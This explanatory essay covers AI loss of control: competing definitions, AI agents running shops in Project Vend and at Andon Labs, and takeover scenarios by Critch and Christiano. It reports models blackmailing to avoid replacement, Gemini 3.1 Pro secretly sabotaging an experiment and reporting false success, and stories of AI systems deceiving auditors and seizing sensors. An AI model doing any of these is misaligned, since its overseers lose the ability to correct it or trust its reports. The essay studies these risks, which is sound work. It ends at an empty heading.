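# How an AI system could go from managing work in a company to acting beyond human control, and why the turning point is hard to specify

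## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system?

In writing on AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control, with no clear path to regaining it. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised this worry in the early days of computing. Interest has revived because AI systems now carry out long stretches of work that people used to do, including some management work.

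An AI system that draws up the staff rota and approves purchases already sounds ordinary, and everyone knows the world run by machines from fiction. Accounts of losing control usually leave out how the first could lead to the second, with a system that approves purchases becoming one that nobody can correct, restrict or switch off. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people in AI policy often treat the subject as close to science fiction, although control is more likely to be lost gradually than all at once.

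The systems in question are mostly AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as email, code or payments. A chatbot returns text for a person to read, whereas an agent restocking a warehouse can check the stock records, write to suppliers, compare their offers and pay one of them without a person checking the steps in between. Developers also run agents in teams, in which a lead agent divides a job among the others.

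AI agents' capabilities have changed a great deal within the year. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, but lost track of longer ones. The report is the nearest thing the field has to a common reference, with more than 100 expert contributors and advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. By November, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that the best public models could complete tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026). METR counts a task length as within reach when a model succeeds half the time, which is a lower bar than "reliably", so the two figures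 are not directly comparable. Still, the February judgement that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible is badly out of date.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Researchers define misalignment by what a system does, so it requires neither malice nor consciousness. It can occur because the developer specified the goal poorly or because training taught the system the wrong lesson. Bengio and colleagues describe an example of the second cause, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

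Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. A purchasing agent whose score depends on this quarter's savings could score well by delaying bills until the next quarter.

Alignment and control are different, though often confused. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) states that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people may also be able to control a misaligned one if their safeguards are good enough. So evidence that a system is misaligned does not by itself show that anyone has lost control of it.

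### What the main definitions count

For Bengio and colleagues, people have lost control when nobody can direct or restrain at least one general-purpose AI system any longer, and when getting that control back would be impossible or extremely costly. Their glossary has a slightly different wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which does not always cover the same cases. If the only remedy were to switch off every large data centre on a continent for a month, the path would be clear but extremely costly, so the situation would meet only the first definition.

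*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording about cost and bases its taxonomy on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery. It cautions that impossible recovery need not mean extinction, since people might live on indefinitely in a world where they no longer matter much.

Bengio and colleagues think loss of control requires three things together: AI systems with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A company decides this part itself when it gives an agent access to the purchasing account.

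Their chapter covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems act to avoid or oppose human oversight. Passive loss of control appears only in a footnote and a glossary entry. In the passive case, people hand important decisions to AI systems, because competitors do so or because they have come to trust the systems, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. This can happen without any system resisting oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both forms in its definition, along with cases where people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

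*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, instead defines loss of control as a failure of oversight. It occurs when the people overseeing an autonomous, general-purpose AI fail to keep it in check, and the results are unintended and "potentially catastrophic". The definition does not mention regaining control. The report also notes that governments and developers have no shared definition of loss of control, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

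Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view and use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a system follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it applies common sense to them. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts without orders, on its own estimate of what people would approve. Each successive kind makes the system more useful but harder to predict. Literal obedience is also dangerous, since an agent told to get surgical gloves at any price might take the instruction at its word, and full delegation already gives control away. Uuk and colleagues therefore place loss of control between these extremes, at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system that is supposed to interpret their wishes.

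An invented case shows how much these definitions differ. A hospital chain puts an AI agent in charge of purchasing but requires a manager to sign every large order. The agent's score depends on how fast it fills the shelves, and it begins to split large orders into small ones that need no signature. Some of these small orders commit the chain to long contracts that no manager would have accepted. An auditor notices after three weeks. The chain cancels the agent's access to payments within the hour and spends $4 million getting out of the contracts.

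This case could count as a loss of control under RAND's definition. Oversight failed to constrain an autonomous system, and the consequences were unintended. The definition also requires them to be "potentially catastrophic", and someone could argue that they were, because a wrong order in a hospital can mean a missing drug. The case looks like a three-week loss of control under the developer-centred definition of Uuk and colleagues. It is a malfunction under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because recovery took only an hour and cost an amount that hospitals can absorb.

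Now suppose that the agent never breaks a rule. Five years later, the hospitals have laid off their buyers, their suppliers deal only with AI agents, and no employee could order insulin if the system stopped. Nobody has tried to overrule the agent, so oversight has not visibly failed, and it is unclear whether RAND's definition applies. Returning the work to people could cost far more than $4 million. This is passive loss on a small scale, and it comes closer to meeting the "extremely costly" test than the case of the rule-breaking agent did.

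### Apollo Research's three degrees

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive and other dangerous behaviour, treats loss of control as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Its researchers measure it by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more harm and stopping any process it has already started. In their comparison to a row of dominoes, interrupting the harm means stopping the row mid-fall and doesn't include standing the fallen pieces back up.

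A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction.

The researchers searched 130 works for scenarios, meaning passages that explain, through a story or a detailed argument, how an outcome comes about. Forty scenarios met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only twelve described their outcome concretely enough for the researchers to put a price on it, which was how they measured both severity and persistence.

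| What happens in the scenario | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks into financial systems, steals billions and bribes people to approve its code | $3 billion | Bounded |
| An email assistant slowly makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| Systems that manage the power grid cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
| A military AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off a regional conflict | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
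| A cybersecurity system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| An escaped AI system helps terrorist groups make and release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| People shut down a web of automated companies and face decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a lethal, highly contagious virus | $120 trillion | Bounded |
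| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Strict |

The researchers give rough prices and explain how they calculated them. For the email assistant, they assumed that an additional 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, would develop an anxiety disorder, and multiplied that number by $2,305 in yearly medical costs. For extinction, they averaged two figures: $600 trillion, from an older estimate that values a life at $50,000, and $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world. They then converted the dollar amounts to a logarithmic scale, where $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The $3 billion theft scores about 64 and the lethal virus about 96.

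The line between Deviation and Bounded loss is at about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. It comes from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security decided how large a disaster must be to count as a national-level event. The department set the threshold for a cyberattack on data at $1 billion, which Apollo adjusted for inflation. The line between Bounded and Strict loss is at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. There is no agreed number for that, and Apollo's placement of the line on its graph is illustrative.

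The graph has separate axes for severity and persistence, but both use the same dollar figure because the published scenarios contain little information about how hard the harm would be to interrupt. All twelve points therefore fall on one diagonal. Uuk and colleagues summarise Bounded loss as high severity with low persistence, such as a terrible accident that ends when someone cuts the power. This is a sensible category in their two-dimensional taxonomy, but no point on the graph could fall in it.

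Money is also an odd way to measure some harms, as the researchers concede, and they suggest measures of health or wellbeing as alternatives. At the $50,000 per life they used for the lethal virus, an event would have to kill 28,000 people before deaths alone moved it from Deviation to Bounded loss.

The lower boundary rests on a debatable inference. Apollo's researchers found no concrete scenario below $1.4 billion and concluded that the term "loss of control" does not cover smaller events, including today's AI mishaps, such as the agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest. But people who write about loss of control write about disasters, so the absence of smaller scenarios may reflect what they find worth describing rather than a change in the nature of the event at $1.4 billion. The line still works well enough for separating minor mishaps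 from catastrophes. That distinction is needed in practice because a legal text such as the EU's code of practice for AI models can, read literally, cover both. The invented hospital case is a Deviation by a wide margin, since it would have to cost 350 times as much to qualify as Bounded loss.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

All of these accounts describe losing control without defining what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, and they define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. This definition does not mention power over a machine. They observe that a farmer who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry, and that power over AI systems would likewise be of little use to people who could not turn it into food, shelter or whatever else they wanted.

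Two conditions on the goals keep the definition from being too easy to satisfy. The goals must be plausibly attainable, which rules out travelling faster than light or planning to win a fair lottery. They must also not be certain to happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling it. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" or "reliable", which depends on the setting. They also separate the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or a loose community, from the system the entity uses to reach it. An AI is usually part of such a system, but a sufficiently autonomous agent can also be an entity.

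To be in control, an entity needs four things. It must be able to set goals and change them later. It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides what to do, and intervenes, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal. It needs what engineers call requisite variety, meaning enough force, speed, reach and range of response to deal with whatever gets in the way. Finally, the parts of the system must be aligned with higher-level goals and with one another.

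In the hospital case, control failed in two of these places at once. The agent's goal of full shelves had diverged from the hospitals' goal of affordable care, so the parts were out of alignment. Sensing had also failed, because the managers watched for large orders and the agent placed small ones. Once the auditor restored sensing, it took an hour to decide and intervene. This diagnosis is more useful than any verdict on whether the episode was a loss of control, because it identifies what the hospitals need to repair.

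The paper's real examples follow the same pattern. Sensing suffers when automated feeds decide what people see of the world, and decision-making suffers when people lose skills they have stopped practising. Courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence and journals flooded with fake submissions run short of variety, because more arrives than they can examine. An Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy was a misaligned part. In the courts and journals, people lose control without any AI system gaining it, a possibility that is easy to miss if we picture loss of control as a machine takeover.

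Chin and colleagues define loss of control broadly enough to include both a mistaken discount and a lethal autonomous weapon. A loss of control in their sense therefore need not be an emergency, and they accept that it has been possible for a long time. Some theorists would also reject their starting point. Chin and colleagues discuss the work of Watson and Brezovec, who hold that nobody controls a political system or a public debate from outside and that one can only disturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues answer that shaping conditions and incentives so that a system tends towards the outcome one wants is already a real, if imperfect, form of control. That seems right for companies at least, because few executives steer by direct command and it would be strange to conclude that they have no control.

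The broad definition is not trivial, because it treats control as relative to who holds it and at what level. In the three weeks before the audit, the hospitals' purchasing department had lost control of its orders, but the board had not lost control of its own goal, which was to treat patients within the year's budget. Goals form a hierarchy, and an entity can lose control of a lower goal while keeping control of the higher one it served. The interests of different holders can also differ. A board may get the savings it wanted from its agents while the nurses lose all say over their working hours, so the same facts amount to control for the board and loss of control for the staff. Chin and colleagues apply the analysis to individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole, and whether control has been lost at one of these scales does not determine whether it has been lost at the others.

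The requirement that goals stay changeable matters most for a company that is doing well. Suppose its agents hit every target every quarter, and the directors then decide they want something else, such as slower growth, another supplier, or people back in the purchasing office. If the directors can no longer make any of these changes, then on this account they have lost part of their control, even though the agents are meeting their targets and none has disobeyed an instruction.

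## What happens when an AI system is given a manager's job?

The hospital chain's purchasing agent is hypothetical, but real AI agents have run several small businesses since 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of shops to see what goes wrong. It started with a vending business in the office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in an experiment the two companies called Project Vend.

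### Project Vend

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, it was managed by Claudius, an agent running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius could search the web, write to wholesalers, ask people to restock the shelves, talk to customers over the messaging service Slack, and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. The email tool sent no real email, though, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. But people did stock what Claudius told them to, so in a modest sense it was managing them.

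Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers, and it refused orders for harmful goods. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Its steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which became popular with customers and which it bought in quantity and sold for less than it had paid. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

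From 31 March to 1 April 2025, Claudius's behaviour became much stranger. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic staff pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send a string of emails to the company's security team. It returned to normal after writing notes about an imaginary meeting with security in which the episode was explained as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

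Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". Many of the failures looked fixable with better tools and models. Companies could adopt an AI manager even if some of the odd failures were never fixed, because it would only have to be competitive with people at a lower cost. In a well-known scenario, the same saving leads management software to spread from firm to firm through the economy. Anthropic also warned that agents based on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons, so that one mishap sets off others.

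Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It had a customer database and a web browser, and it could see what it had paid for each item. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Staff still withheld access to a payment interface, so that a person had to approve every purchase.

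They also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Judged on discounts alone, Cash would have looked like a success, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up an item's whole price instead of the part a discount would have given up.

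The business began making steady weekly profits in October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic gives most of the credit to tools and checklists, and thinks the profits may have come despite the chief executive. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. A company that appoints one agent to supervise another may therefore get much less oversight than its organisation chart suggests.

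Many of the remaining weaknesses involved authority. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard, although it had no power to hire anyone and the $10 hourly wage was below California's minimum. It accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was now the chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to put Cash back in charge. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law. Anthropic suspects that much of this stems from training models to be helpful. These failures suggest that an outsider could take over an AI-run business by talking to the AI, though none of them looks like resistance to oversight.

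### The agentic misalignment study

An agent that works against its employer poses a different problem from one that is easily fooled. In 2025 Anthropic tested for this by giving models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the model's assigned goal conflicted with what the company now wanted. The model could respond by doing harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios tested for corporate espionage and murder.

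Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short summary of its later work. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests of this type, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test.

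A common objection is that the scenario was contrived, since few real inboxes contain a threat, a motive and the means to act together. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about how AI systems behave in stories, much of it from science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of misbehavior.

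This explanation may not make the result less worrying, because a model that acts out a story with a real email account still sends the email. The fallback happened because nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations without tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but not for a model with an inbox and a job to do. A company makes the same change when it moves a model from answering questions to running a department.

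The zero scores also may not carry over to situations unlike the test. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the test, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Training the model to give thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma generalised better. It matched the best results of training on the test-like scenarios while using about one twenty-eighth as much text.

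Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, give the fullest reply to the criticism that such tests are contrived. They accept that simulations never perfectly match real deployments, and that they went looking for bad behaviour. They see the cases as early warning signs, which developers should measure and fix before they give agents more authority. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being in a test, though they add that it could still have suspected this without saying so.

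One of the new scenarios is close to a management job. An agent has worked on a research project for two months and become the team's informal technical lead. It objects to an experiment, and the human project leader overrules it and restricts where it can post. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly altered the work so that the experiment had no effect, and reported a routine success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

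Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, hid an action once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Several of those ten blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs. This difference matters a lot because a project leader can quickly reverse an open refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. Its sabotage may be partly a reaction to the test, although it hid its actions nearly as often in the runs where it didn't mention one.

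### AI managers with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, Luna approved orders, art consignments and changes to the staff rota without asking anyone first, but took a broken checkout tool to "the Board". An AI system's account of its own job is weak evidence, though this one fits Stan's reporting.

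An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs staff told Euronews (2026) that it secured the permits, found the suppliers, advertised for baristas and interviewed them by phone. In these businesses, a lead agent also delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other AI agents, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

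Neither business has done well so far. Luna's account fell from $100,000 to $61,000 in five months, according to the news outlet Nasha Niva. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* put the café's sales at a little over $5,700 in its first weeks, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. New shops often lose money at first, so these figures are weak evidence of how good the management is.

In August Luna became, as far as Andon Labs knows, the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy beforehand but then lost track of it, and according to TechFeed it formally recorded only six of the late arrivals. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, admitted that the question was leading. Luna recommended dismissal,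 and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

Some observers think the project is overblown. Barmann, in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026), saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. An employee told Pirate Wires, in *the first human fired by ai*, that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had. Andon Labs does benefit from the attention, but many of the details it has released, such as the forgotten policy and the leading question, make its agent look worse, which is some reason to believe them.

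Luna's authority is wide but easy to revoke. Andon Labs holds the lease, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The company can also change the managing model. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, and a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, shows it running on Claude Fable 5.2. But Andon Labs does not expect the arrangement to last. It added "For now" to its promise about livelihoods, and its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage".

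Another of its agents, Vendo, took orders from about 25 journalists at *Fortune* before a conference. One journalist asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a person, and it refused. The journalist was a customer, and a human shop manager shouldn't resign just because a customer asks. The important test is whether an agent gives way to the people entitled to remove it, and Vendo's refusal is not evidence either way.

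### What a manager's powers would give a misaligned system

Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control are capability, propensity and opportunity. A management job gives an AI system the opportunity. The job comes with ordinary powers that every middle manager needs, so a company would grant them without thinking of them as dangerous.

Managers need information about staff, contracts and plans. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes how Luna watches its employees through the shop's security cameras. The OECD's incident database lists this as a harm to the workers' rights under the title *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). A misaligned system could use a manager's access to information to learn which transactions people check, who doubts its work, and when the company plans to replace it. The models in the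 2025 study learned of their replacement through their ordinary access to company email. A misaligned system could also use private details about colleagues to threaten them.

A misaligned AI system with a budget could act outside the company by renting computing power, buying services, or paying contractors who don't know what their work is for. Anthropic's first Vend report raised the possibility that more capable AI systems may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Spending limits help, but the agent in the invented hospital example got around its limit by splitting its orders. The Project Vend agent could not pay for anything without a person, whereas Luna has a corporate card.

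An AI system that can assign work to people can have them do physical tasks it can't do itself. It can also divide a job so that no single worker understands the whole. A misaligned system could assign the checking of its output to the most overworked reviewer, or move a persistent critic to another project. If it can hire and fire, it can choose who is in a position to object. AI subordinates may object even less than human workers, particularly when they run on the same model, and there can be many more of them. In July 2026, one agent directed hundreds of others.

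Reporting upwards is probably the most valuable of these powers, because the people at the top know the company largely through what their managers tell them. Chin and colleagues would call this the sensing part of the control loop. A manager who controls the reports can keep the other three powers for longer, since a department that appears to be doing well is unlikely to lose its budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro's report of a routine success is the clearest example of deliberate deception here, but a confused system can also file false reports, and its superiors can't tell from the report alone whether it meant to deceive them. Vendo, overwhelmed by simultaneous requests, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, which it could not legally have done.

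More layers could make this worse. The essay *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* applies to AI an older argument about human companies. According to that argument, only the people at the top and bottom of a hierarchy are in touch with reality, everyone in between works on looking good to their direct boss, and the distortion grows faster than the number of layers. The essay presents the extension to AI as a conjecture and gives no data for it. A manager who replied to the essay expected AI to reduce the number of layers instead, because a director with good software could oversee more teams directly.

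In either case, someone above the AI manager needs a source of facts other than the manager's reports. Andon Labs could bring up all 17 late arrivals because its own people had been watching the shop. If it had relied on Luna's formal records, it would have known about only six.

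## How could authority that people hand over become impossible to take back?

Andon Labs could dismiss Luna tomorrow, because its staff know how the business works and other companies would suffer little from the change. Several researchers have described how both conditions could disappear across a whole economy without any AI system seizing power. In their accounts, people hand over authority through a long series of reasonable decisions and later find that taking it back would do too much harm.

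### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells the story of a "Production Web" of automated companies. The story ends in human extinction, although nobody in it wants that and no single person or system causes it.

The handover begins when tech companies sell "management assistants", programs that analyze a firm's cash flow, workflows, messages and office relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers use them because the advice is good. At this stage a manager can still ignore a recommendation, and a firm that cancels its subscription loses only the advice.

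Managers then discover that the software can direct their staff and settle disputes for them. Letting it do so saves them work and saves the firm salaries. The firm can still put a person back in charge, but as the people who knew the job retire or find other work, there are fewer left to teach it. The firm would have to pay a salary again and get through some months of poor work while the new person learns.

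Competition then takes the choice away from individual firms. The software spreads through almost every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives, while firms that keep human decision-makers fall behind. Even a small saving can be enough to cause this. Suppose two supermarket chains each spend $98 for every $100 of sales, including $5 on management. One automates its management for $1 and cuts its prices by 3%. It now takes in $97 and spends $94 on the same goods, so its profit rises from $2 to $3. The other chain has to match the new prices to keep its customers, and loses $1 on the same goods. Its directors may distrust the software, but they can refuse it only as long as shareholders will cover the losses. A government could still impose the same limits on every chain at once.

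Next, largely automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, because they can close deals faster than any human negotiator. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, and the group no longer needs anything from outside companies. One firm develops engineering software that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. People can still regulate the firms, tax them or buy elsewhere. But most of the firms have no workers left to strike, and a government that closes one firm also cuts off the firms that rely on it.

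Banks with human managers are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies. As a result, auditors lose the payment records that used to show them what a company was doing. A regulator could still demand new records, but would have to work out what to ask for and then trust the firms' own systems to supply it.

By now the directors cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. They can still vote for a change of course, but they have no evidence to justify one, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Courts are little help either because, as Critch points out, competition law judges companies largely by whether consumers benefit, and consumers are doing very well.

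By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

People keep most of their legal rights through nearly all of this, but what they would lose by using those rights grows from a subscription to their society's food supply. The weakest point in the story is that Critch does not explain who guards the factories or why the police and the army could not walk in, and without an explanation the ending does not follow.

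### The same ending by other routes

In Critch's "engineering first" version, coding assistants replace engineers before anyone automates management, and one of the companies later adds software that decides what to build. In a "banks adapt" version, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or fall behind. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, which partly answers the question about the police and the army. In the fastest version, automated traders reach deals with almost every major company within 150 days, and later win over the public with free houses.

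Critch calls what these stories have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Competition works similarly, because it rewards whichever firm, bank or country replaces a slow human step with a faster automated one. Aligning or shutting down a single company's AI would therefore not be enough, since a competitor would take its place. Critch wants AI systems to have strong preferences against marginalising people, but he thinks someone also has to reduce the competitive pressure.

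The retellings make the idea clear, but one person wrote them all and chose their endings, so their agreement is poor evidence that a real economy would end up in the same place.

### What if every AI system does what its owner wants?

Researchers who discussed the post asked why a company would stop serving people if its AI systems were aligned. One of them was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has written two scenarios of this kind. He accepted that competition would make companies automate and produce a great deal. But he argued that an aligned AI chief executive would pass the proceeds to the shareholders, who need food and air like everyone else. If farmland were running out, it would tell the board and invest in farmland. Supporting people would also cost very little in such a rich economy, so companies that paid for it would fall behind their competitors very slowly.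 On this view, the companies Critch describes must contain misaligned systems, and the remedy is to align each system with its user.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that boards would choose less of it. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to carry on without consulting them, even if it warns them that its decisions will then suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they reach no agreement, and competition law makes agreements between rivals difficult. The boards end up with a result none of them wanted, even though each system followed its instructions.

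This is the best reply to the objection. It explains convincingly how directors could lose touch with their own company, but it explains extinction less well. An honest system that skips the regular meeting could still tell the directors that the drinking water is running out. Christiano considered a system that keeps its owners content while its actions lead to their deaths a central example of misalignment. Another participant added that a few governments control much of the world's wealth and military force, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. So the story's ending requires either AI systems that mislead people about where things are heading or governments that know and still fail to agree. The slow progress of climate negotiations suggests that governments could fail this way, though they would probably act faster on a shortage of oxygen.

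### Judging AI systems by their results

The scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) show where the misalignment could come from. The paper begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether he should, because no quick measurement shows whether the help has worked. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favours goals that are easy to measure.

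Institutions give AI systems a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Profit stands in for value to customers, and the number of reported crimes stands in for safety. At first, reported crimes fall mostly because the police prevent crimes. But an AI system that searches widely enough for ways to lower the number will find that it can also suppress complaints and hide its failures. People correct the proxy when they notice such problems, but eventually this work becomes so complicated that they hand it to AI systems with proxies of their own. States that try to slow this process fall behind economically and militarily.

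*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) applies the idea to a society that handles AI more competently than Christiano expects. AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. Soon nobody can judge the designs, so people judge the results. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and cities stay safe in war games. But an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine. People respond sensibly by penalising any success that later proves false, auditing the auditors and adding more cameras.

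Each repair works, but it also gives the AI systems more reason to prevent reports of trouble. While people still understand the factories, the only reliable way to prevent reports is to prevent the trouble. Later, people cannot tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI system, and training rewarded that system when no one reported problems. Finally, the machines disable or take over the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

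Partway through this story, people could still shut everything down and leave the new factories idle while experts investigated. But no country can shut everything down alone without accepting military irrelevance, and its AI systems can show it good forecasts of what would happen. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. He said anyone who later wanted to undo it would face opposition from the AI systems doing nearly everything in the world.

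Christiano does not think it is bad in itself to depend on things one doesn't understand. In a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that he could not explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse, but that he trusts someone to make decisions there that serve goals he likes. In his story, however, no person can explain the automated factories, while somebody at Amazon can explain the warehouse.

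Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted in the comments on *What failure looks like* that this in-between state could last. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to align the next ones and reverse most of the manipulation, but if people had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period might be brief, but he had focused on it because it was the last time anyone could have avoided disaster. His median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the stories describe how he thought failure would look, not the outcome he thought most likely.

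### Gradual disempowerment

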